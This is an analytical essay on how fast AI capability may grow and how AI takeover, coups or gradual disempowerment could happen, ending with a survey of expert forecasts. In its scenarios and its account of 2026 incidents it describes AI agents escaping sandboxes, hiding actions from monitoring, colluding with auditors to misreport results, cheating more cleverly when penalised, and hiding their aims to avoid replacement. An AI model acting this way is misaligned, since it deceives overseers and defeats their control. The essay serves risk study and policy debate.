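The most doubtful part of the account is the step from controlling one company to controlling the world. The July incident showed that agents could take over computers, but Christiano himself says that it and similar events did very little harm. Zvi calls the claim that such an incident could snowball "a key crux for many people" and suspects that most of them don't believe it. He finds it plausible because an AI that had secretly taken over its own grading would have a reason to stop people from undoing this. But he also lists better outcomes, in which the AI gets its reward and wants nothing more, the AI decides that going further is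 too risky, or people discover the problem while it is still practical to fix.

How AIs would use their power is a separate disagreement. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil differ over how well people would be treated by AIs that far outnumbered and outthought them, and over how reassuring it is that present systems mostly seem nice. People can still switch present systems off, so the good behaviour of these systems is limited evidence of how an AI would act if people couldn't switch it off.

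### Rivals might act first

Everything so far assumes that other countries wait while the leader prepares. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the project, covertly if possible and with missiles if necessary. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already roughly describes the world, and that governments should make it more stable by keeping data centres away from cities and agreeing to inspections.

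If they are right, a visible lead is partly self-defeating, because the closer it comes to being decisive, the more reason others have to attack the leader. Suppose a country rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the expected harm from a strike, including the risk of a wider war, at 20. If a strike would halve the rival's chance of gaining control, it is worth making once that chance exceeds 40%. At 30%, the strike would prevent an expected harm of 15, which is less than the 20 it causes, while at 50% it would prevent 25.

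The calculation depends on the threatened country's beliefs, which may be wrong. A government could start a war to prevent a takeover that was never going to happen, or fail to prevent a real one because it thought the danger was unrealistic.

Zvi is sceptical of the plan for this second reason. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he writes that deterrence works only if the leader believes that another power takes superintelligence seriously, would act to stop it, and would either succeed or start an all-out war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Superintelligence is harder to recognise than a bomb, and a developer might hide its work or spread it over many sites.

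He also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to delay a project by months, but the developer would have backups, and sabotage by insiders should get harder as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. A four-month delay could wipe out most of a six-month lead, but the leader could then start again, so the saboteur would have to keep succeeding while the leader improved its defences.

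Deterrence also works better against a government than against an AI that has escaped the government's control. A government can decide that superintelligence isn't worth a war. Threatening to bomb a data centre does little to deter an AI that already has copies of itself elsewhere, though bombing the data centre earlier might have prevented the escape.

### Taking over a state from within

A small group that could get control of its country's government might not have to outmatch the world, or even the country's own army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger for Forethought in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of other people, who can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, for example, the coup collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. AI that could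 do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways someone could use AI to take control. A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others believe are safe, and those systems might pass it on when they help design their successors. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Amadori and colleagues add that a single engineer or hacker might be able to plant a hidden way of controlling a superintelligence, and warn of "snap coups".

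These routes need a much smaller lead than world conquest does. The first can work even if foreign rivals have better AI, as long as the leader's AI can replace the people who would otherwise refuse. The second depends on nobody finding the hidden loyalty, so a company could have a large public lead without knowing whom its AI really serves. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful systems.

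The new rulers would still have to deal with other countries. If the state they seized was already far enough ahead to dominate the world, they would inherit that position, and they might use it even if the elected leaders they replaced never would have. If the state had no such lead, the coup would produce a dictatorship with foreign rivals, some with nuclear weapons.

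## What changes if capability grows gradually?

A large lead is most dangerous when nobody else is prepared for it, so it matters how suddenly the leader's AI improved. In two hypothetical worlds, AI becomes 32 times as capable, on some agreed scale, and ends up better than people at everything. This takes a month in the sudden world and five years in the gradual one, where capability doubles every year.

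### Two worlds compared

Suppose the leader's nearest rival is six months behind and copies nothing. In the gradual world, the rival always has about 71% of the leader's capability ($2^{-1/2}$). In the sudden world, it has about 3% (1/32) once the leader has jumped, and it can't start the same jump for another five months. During those months, one company has the only advanced AI, whereas in the gradual world several companies have similar systems at every stage, and many of their customers use them too.

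People in the gradual world can also learn from accidents. Two years before the end, their AI is a quarter as capable as it will become. If an agent that capable misbehaved, it could badly damage a bank or a power company, but people could probably still stop it. In the sudden world, AI has only 1/32 of its final capability until the last month, so people would learn much less from its accidents about what was coming.

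Governments act more slowly than developers work or accidents happen. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The EU's AI Act was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. If a serious accident happened in the first year of a five-year takeoff, lawmakers working at that speed would finish a few months before the takeoff ended. In a one-month takeoff they would finish more than three years after it ended, and the outcome would depend on people who can act within days, such as the company's managers, the security services and the head of government.

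Gradual growth also helps safety researchers, who can try a method on one generation of AI, see where it fails and improve it before the next generation arrives. If capability jumps suddenly, their method has to work the first time, on a system far beyond anything they have tested.

Christiano argues that the best AI would arrive in a world already transformed by weaker systems, which implies that a soft takeoff would cause more upheaval in the near future than a sudden one. If both reached the same final level on the same day, AI a year earlier would be 16 times as capable in the soft takeoff as in the sudden one.

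Weaker AI systems would help people defend themselves against a stronger one, since they would already have found and fixed many of the flaws it might exploit. But people would also have put the weaker systems in charge of factories and robots, which a stronger, power-seeking AI could then take over.

### Is the extra time worth having?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many people at the company think the safest course is for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive soon and take off slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for this view without fully endorsing it. The argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems, lawmakers usually act after they have seen a problem,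 and the public has time to adapt.

Developing AI sooner might make sense if it made the takeoff slower. A long ban on large training runs, for example, would let unused chips pile up. When the ban ended, a developer could use them all at once and produce a sudden jump in capability.

One commenter on the post replies that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another guesses that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. On that guess, pausing is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it, and a third commenter thinks it is worth ten for alignment research. But this argument against pausing has become weaker as AI has improved. Once AI is doing much of the research at the leading companies, a pause adds time with powerful systems, which is the most valuable kind of time according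 to this argument.

The hope for repeated attempts depends largely on using each generation of AI to help align the next. Suppose each model has a 95% chance of passing on the right aims to its successor. If people don't correct any mistakes, the chance that the aims are still right is 77% after five generations and 36% after twenty. The plan also assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, which may stop being true when the AI is smarter than the people checking its work.

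There is already some evidence that correction can fail. Christiano and Wiblin report that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Repeated correction could then remove only the failures that people can see.

### Will people heed the warnings?

Safety researchers call a small or medium-sized accident a "warning shot" if it reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. A gradual takeoff allows more warning shots, but how people respond to them matters at least as much as how many there are.

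Suppose that each year of takeoff brings a 40% chance of a serious accident, and that each accident has a 25% chance of leading to effective action. The chance of effective action is then about 41% over five years, compared with less than 1% over a single month. If only one accident in twenty leads to effective action, the five-year chance falls to about 10%. These invented figures show how people could have years of warning and still be unlikely to act on it effectively.

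Warnings might also become rarer as AI improves. In one of Christiano's stories, a factory's AI colludes with the AI auditing it to report an excellent quarter, and people find out. Yudkowsky warned that an AI that planned further ahead might behave well until it could hide what it was doing. People would see fewer accidents and might conclude that the problem was going away.

Accidents don't always make society wiser. If AI advisers misled politicians or a surveillance system collapsed, the damage to trust and institutions could make the next problem harder to handle. People might also miss what was happening. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a summary by Zvi, Christiano says that the leading developers' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

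### Do rivals keep each other in check?

If several developers have similar AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest. They also have an interest in exposing each other's mistakes, and their AI systems are good enough to find them.

But competition discourages caution. A developer that spends three months testing a model while its rivals are a few weeks behind will lose its lead, and perhaps its customers. Having more developers also creates more chances for an accident. If each has a 3% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such accident within five years is 14% with a single developer and 78% with ten, assuming the accidents are independent. With ten, though, the other nine might be able to contain the damage. Ten developers are safer than one only if defence is easier than attack, or if a failure would be far worse with only one developer.

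CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes a case where defence is harder. A fictional leading company makes a breakthrough, and rivals hire away its researchers. Four months later, another company releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, with safeguards against misuse. A research collective removes the safeguards, and hackers use the model, which can no longer be withdrawn, to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The harm occurs without any single actor dominating the world.

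Rivalry between companies also doesn't guarantee rivalry between their AIs. Developers use similar methods and data, so their systems might end up with similar aims and find it easy to cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. AIs with different aims might still reach a bargain. In "Flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several superintelligent systems each run an industry. To avoid fighting, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, which creates a balance of power in which people have no share.

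### Losing control without a seizure of power

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two disasters that could result from the ordinary use of AI. In one, people give AI systems targets they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported life satisfaction. But reported crime also falls when victims stop going to the police. As AI gets better at hitting its targets, the results drift further from what people wanted, and people gradually lose the power to change course, with no single moment at which they lose control.

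In the other scenario, training accidentally produces systems with aims of their own, such as staying switched on. They behave well while people can still replace them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack puts some of them in situations unlike any in their training. Their failures cause others to fail, and after the crisis people can't get rid of the systems that remain.

The factory story shows how sensible people could let something like this happen. After catching the two AIs, they install more sensors and change the rewards, and this works for a while. But after each repair, the AIs still earn rewards for good readings. Eventually the easiest way to guarantee good readings is to control the sensors and keep people away from them.

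Critch's "Production Web" (2021) puts more weight on competition. Companies adopt software that advises their managers, then let it do the managing. Companies run entirely by AI outcompete the rest and trade more and more with each other. They aim only to produce as much as they can, and in time they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people are certain this is happening, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to everyone's basic needs for anyone to stop them.

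One careless company could be enough to start the process. Suppose ten equal companies share a market. One hands everything over to AI and doubles its output every year, while the others keep people in charge and grow by 5% a year. Within three and a half years, the automated company will be producing more than the other nine combined. Critch argues that making one company's AI safe wouldn't help much, because a less careful competitor would take its place.

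One objection to this story is that the owners need water and oxygen too. If their AI did what they wanted, it would warn them, and it might help them negotiate an agreement with other companies. The story therefore requires either AI that doesn't serve its owners or owners who can't agree to stop even with very capable help. The difficulty of reaching agreement on climate change is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although far fewer people would need to agree if a handful of companies dominated production.

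Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work, institutions have less reason to look after people. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep influence in the others, since automated companies could pay for lobbying and AI could produce much of what voters read and watch.

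Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many countries they have considerable political power because they vote and the law protects their property. But the people who run those countries have parents and expect to grow old, which gives them reasons to be generous that AI officials would not have. The argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about people failing to resist it. They would have years to notice the change, but the longer they waited, the more income they would have to give up to reverse it.

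### Which disasters need speed or a single winner?

Seven well-known accounts of AI takeover differ in how much they depend on a jump in capability and on one AI getting ahead. In all seven, very capable AI ends up making the most important decisions and pursues aims people wouldn't choose.

| Scenario | Needs a jump? | Who takes over? | How it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One AI | It becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's |
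| Flash economy | Yes | Several AIs | Each runs an industry, and they divide up the world |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many AIs | They pursue targets that people can measure |
| The factory and its auditor | No | Many AIs | They make the world look good instead of making it good |
| Production Web | No | Many AIs | They maximise production |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many AIs | They hide their aims, then break free in a crisis |
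| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | No | One AI | It buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead |

Of the seven dangers, only the first needs both a sudden jump in AI capability and a single winner. Five would remain possible if AI never advanced in a jump, and five would remain possible if no AI could get far ahead of the others. So reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by one actor don't rule out most of these dangers, however likely or unlikely each one is.

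The gradual scenarios also differ in how long people have. If the targets cover most of what people care about, life might stay pleasant for a long time, and some people might never be seriously harmed. AIs that care only about production would start using up essential resources as soon as nobody could stop them. AIs with hidden aims could act even earlier, because they wouldn't have to keep appearing to behave well. They would need only enough power to prevent people from regaining control.

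### What happened after the warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 partly test whether warnings change behaviour. AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about such incidents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

In September, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing down enough for safety work to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

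That same month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of their sealed environments. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

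The US government's response became lighter as the incidents continued. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the White House then apparently "went in the other direction". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord that promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

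Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable. Leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model.

Competition continued through November, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models. *AI #195* (Zvi) reports these releases and Anthropic's stock-market flotation. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work.

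CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January.

The warnings led companies to improve their security, give outsiders more access and slow some of their most advanced work. But OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay is about six weeks for one model, when Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two for everyone. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's delay the warnings caused, because Amodei said it wasn't a response to any specific incident.

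Amodei and then OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all of that access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI complains in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

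None of the year's incidents was a large disaster, so they can't show how people would react to one. They suggest that companies respond to a modest warning within days by fixing whatever went wrong, but are much slower to accept a competitive disadvantage.

### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

By November 2026, some people thought the argument about an intelligence explosion was distracting from progress that was already extraordinary. In three years, AI had gone from failing at simple sums to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody counted that as an explosion. At this pace, AI would surpass people in most fields within a few years even without one.

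On this view, slowing down wouldn't achieve much. If an explosion were due in 2028, halving the pace of progress would only postpone it until 2030. Preventing it would require a complete halt, and companies and countries would have too much to gain from breaking it. Once an explosion began, alignment researchers would immediately fall behind.

Even if AI's capability rose smoothly, it could transform one industry after another in short bursts. Businesses tend to adopt a technology when it becomes good enough to pay for itself, and productivity then rises quickly for a while before leveling off, as happened with electrification.

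The argument is right that very powerful AI doesn't depend on an explosion, which is a good reason not to relax if the feedback loop is weak. But people could do more with two extra years than the argument implies. Halving the pace would give researchers twice as long with each generation of AI, and two years is the full term of a US Congress. The argument also leaves out who would hold the AI. An explosion could put one developer far ahead, while steady progress would more likely leave several close together, and people would need different defences in each case.

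### Which policies help?

Protecting model weights is useful whether AI capability grows suddenly or gradually. It keeps thieves from getting the only advanced AI after a sudden jump, and it makes it easier for a careful developer to slow down if growth is gradual. Alignment research also helps in both cases, though methods that need many rounds of trial and error may not be ready in time for a sudden jump.

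The timing of safety checks matters because a sudden jump in capability would happen inside a company, before it had shipped anything. In June, Anthropic proposed that AI models, like aircraft, should pass inspection before they ship, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's November proposals deal with a sudden jump better, because they would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.

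He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The table shows how this and several other policies apply in the two worlds.

| Policy | Sudden world | Gradual world |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Helps | Helps |
| Risk checks before internal use | Helps | Helps |
| Evaluators inside companies | Helps if they can stop work at once | Helps |
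| A 60- to 90-day wait between generations | Helps if the jump takes several generations | Adds 10 to 15 months over five generations |
| Reporting serious incidents within 15 days | Probably too slow | Helps |
| Making companies pay for harm | Too late | Helps |
| Open-weight models as a check on the leader | Barely helps, because they are too far behind | Helps, but also arms attackers |
| Keeping people in essential jobs and sharing the wealth | Too slow | Helps against gradual disempowerment |

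Critics doubt that the waiting period is long enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, told reporters that Amodei's proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval.

Regulators who wanted to limit the pace would also need a way to measure it. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's suggestion to track how well its models predict text before further training. This measure is hard to dispute, but it would miss improvements from later training, which have been some of the most important in recent years.

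Some policies matter mainly if takeoff is sudden, such as looking for secret projects and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. A government can't negotiate a shutdown agreement during a one-month takeoff, but it could negotiate one after the first serious accident if takeoff is gradual.

The same policy can also help if capability grows gradually and do harm if it jumps. Developing AI quickly, so that unused chips don't pile up, could make a takeoff smoother if computing power largely determines its speed. If a jump is coming anyway, hurrying leaves less time to prepare. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guesses that hurrying would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 50% in the first case and lower it from 1% to 0% in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance overall and holding back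 gives 3%. But this result depends on the guess that humanity would almost certainly not survive the second case under either policy. If holding back gave a 60% chance of survival there, it would be the better policy, with a chance of about 33% overall.

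## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Whether to hurry or hold back depends partly on how likely each kind of takeoff is. Many people have published probabilities, but they concern four different events: very capable AI arriving by some date, AI improving very quickly around then, AI taking control from people, and one actor dominating everyone else. Someone could give the first a 90% chance and the last a 1% chance without contradicting themselves. When forecasters shortened their "timelines" in November 2026, Zvi listed six things the word could mean, from the date AI first has some ability to the date everyone is dead.

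### When will very capable AI arrive?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Combining the experts' two figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

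The AI Futures Project expects something similar far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. At that point, a leading company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The team gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

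The team defines that second kind of AI as better than top experts at virtually every task, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition, so the gap of about two decades is a real disagreement. The panel answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which may explain part of the gap. But even before that assessment, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030.

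METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the team's revision. The team calculates that, if METR is right, AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that comes five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. It then extends several recent trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to pick promising ideas, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027, and people's own reports of how much AI helps them give mid-2028.

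In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's detailed computer model of AI progress, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The team now keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The dates are later if the team also requires the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

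This method assumes that METR's estimate is correct, but because the model made such a result so unlikely, the result is also a reason to doubt the estimate or the model. Suppose someone trusted the model's 4%, and thought METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. They should then be only 25% confident that the speed-up is real. The team evidently trusts METR more than its old model. It considers several reasons why the model might have been wrong, but reaches no firm conclusion. The agreement between the team's methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on recent data about one company.

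Zvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

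Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has long argued that AI models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job, so his forecast doesn't come from taking test scores at face value.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Either Anthropic's acceleration has causes that OpenAI doesn't share, or AI speeds up research less than METR thinks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the AI Futures forecasts with his figures on real research tasks, which also point to a slower pace.

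### How fast will it improve?

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about an intelligence explosion several times. One question presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In the 2023 survey, 53% of respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

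Respondents also estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So a typical respondent found the feedback argument plausible but didn't expect a hard takeoff.

According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. They disagree less here than their views of the future might suggest, and both think that even a 20% chance calls for serious preparation.

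In 2022 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, whenever it might come, at roughly one in three. In November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year if developers didn't slow down.

Christiano seems to have changed his mind about timing but not about continuity. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he says he is happy with many of his past predictions, but that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He still describes a gradual process, in which AI does more and more of the research and so increases both the quantity and quality of that research. Zvi comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

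By Christiano's own 2018 test, however, this would probably be a fast takeoff. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, so it won't have doubled over the four years to late 2027. If superintelligence arrived then and soon doubled output within a single year, there would have been no earlier four-year doubling, which the test requires for a slow takeoff. The takeoff would count as slow only if regulation or a shortage of factories held the economy back for several years.

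### Will AI take control?

Christiano's highest figure is for an AI takeover. In his first Toronto lecture, he says the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the real chance is much lower because people won't be that reckless, but he still calls it exceptionally high. In Christiano and Wiblin, he also warns that no quantitative model or set of similar past cases supports any such number, so each one is somebody's opinion.

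He says the risk of losing control in the next year alone looks more like 10% than 1%, and is significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. He puts the chance of superintelligence at one in three, so if people could lose control within the year only to such a system, he must think they would do so in roughly 30% or more of the cases in which it arrived.

Surveys of researchers have produced lower numbers, though for a different question. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of AI Impacts' surveys, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how extinction would come about. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that there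 should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers are concerned about the danger. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not whether they imagine it coming from one AI, many AIs or people misusing them.

### Will one actor win?

Only one of these surveys separated a single AI's takeover from other disasters. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to estimate the probability of each of these causes:

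- one AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination
- many AIs that training has accidentally made power-seeking take control
- AIs pursue easily measured targets until people lose some of their influence over the future
- AI makes a war between people catastrophic
- people deliberately misuse AI in some other way
- something else happens

The second and third causes come from the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median answer for each of the five named causes was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. But researchers disagreed widely. For the single hostile AI, a quarter answered 5% or less and a quarter 20% or more. Each cause received 70% or more from at least one researcher. The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (as certain as the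 odds of a fair die).

Since entering the field, 69% of the researchers had lowered their probability estimate for the single hostile AI scenario. Clarke and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the researchers considered fast takeoff less plausible, because some may have decided that another disaster would probably happen first.

These shares assume that a catastrophe happens. If the single hostile AI has a 12% share, its overall probability is 1.2% for someone who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely and 6% for someone who thinks it is 50% likely. The definition of catastrophe was very broad. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, if anyone had built one. One of the organisers confirmed this but doubted that many respondents had thought of it.

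The survey is also more than six years old, and better data are scarce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still describes a lack of data on which arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible.

### The forecasts side by side

| Kind | Event | Who and when | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional at all mainly non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
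| Arrival | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No large deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
| Arrival | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Same | 35–65% |
| Arrival | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Redwood Research, 2026 | None | Just under 30% |
| Arrival | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year | Christiano, November 2026 | No slowdown | About 33% |
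| Speed | AI vastly better than people at every profession within two years of overtaking them | AI Impacts' respondents, 2022 | AI overtakes people | Median 10% |
| Speed | Fast takeoff | Christiano, 2022 | None | About 33% |
| Speed | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Erdil and Kokotajlo, November 2026 | None | About 20% and over 50% |
| Takeover | AI takes control | Christiano, November 2026 | People build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
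| Takeover | People lose control within a year | Christiano, November 2026 | Developers go at full speed | Well over 10% |
| One actor | One hostile AI quickly comes to dominate the world | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | An existential catastrophe due to AI | Median 10–12.5% |
| One actor | One project or AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Kokotajlo, 2019 | Soft takeoff | At least 30% |

Only the last two rows concern a single winner. Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument behind his 30% figure, which is the probability of having the advantage, not of using it successfully. The 2020 survey covers only a hostile AI, so it leaves out a company or government that uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

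On average, survey respondents gave 15% to 18% to each of the three scenarios in which AI ends up in control, so the scenario with a single AI made up roughly a third of the total. Applying that share to Christiano's estimate of about 50% would give one AI a chance of about 17%. He might choose a very different share, since the takeover he imagines could involve a great many AIs acting together.

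### How independent are the forecasters?

Many of the people who shortened their forecasts in November 2026 were reacting to METR's assessment, and Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions. If METR made a mistake, their forecasts probably reflect it too. Combining forecasts improves accuracy little when their errors are similar. For example, if the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent forecasters.

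These forecasters also know each other. Mother Jones describes the researchers who worry most about existential risk from AI as a small world. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion.

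METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. One co-author of the Anthropic assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff to withdraw in such cases and doesn't take money from the AI developers.

The few people who study takeoff full-time inevitably read each other's work, so when several of them announce the same change of mind within two weeks, it is closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Their close contact doesn't make them wrong, and they still disagree about a good deal, as the 6% shows.

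Surveying a wider group has its own problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that people who thought the subject was silly may not have responded to earlier surveys, which would make the average answer too high.

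By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed were most worried about existential risk. But this is a ranking of worries, and someone could think that AI has a 10% chance of taking over and still worry more about harm it is already doing.

### How have earlier forecasts fared?

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, compared computers with the brain's processing power and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made the same kind of comparison and predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Moravec's first date was too early, but Kurzweil and Legg could still be right.

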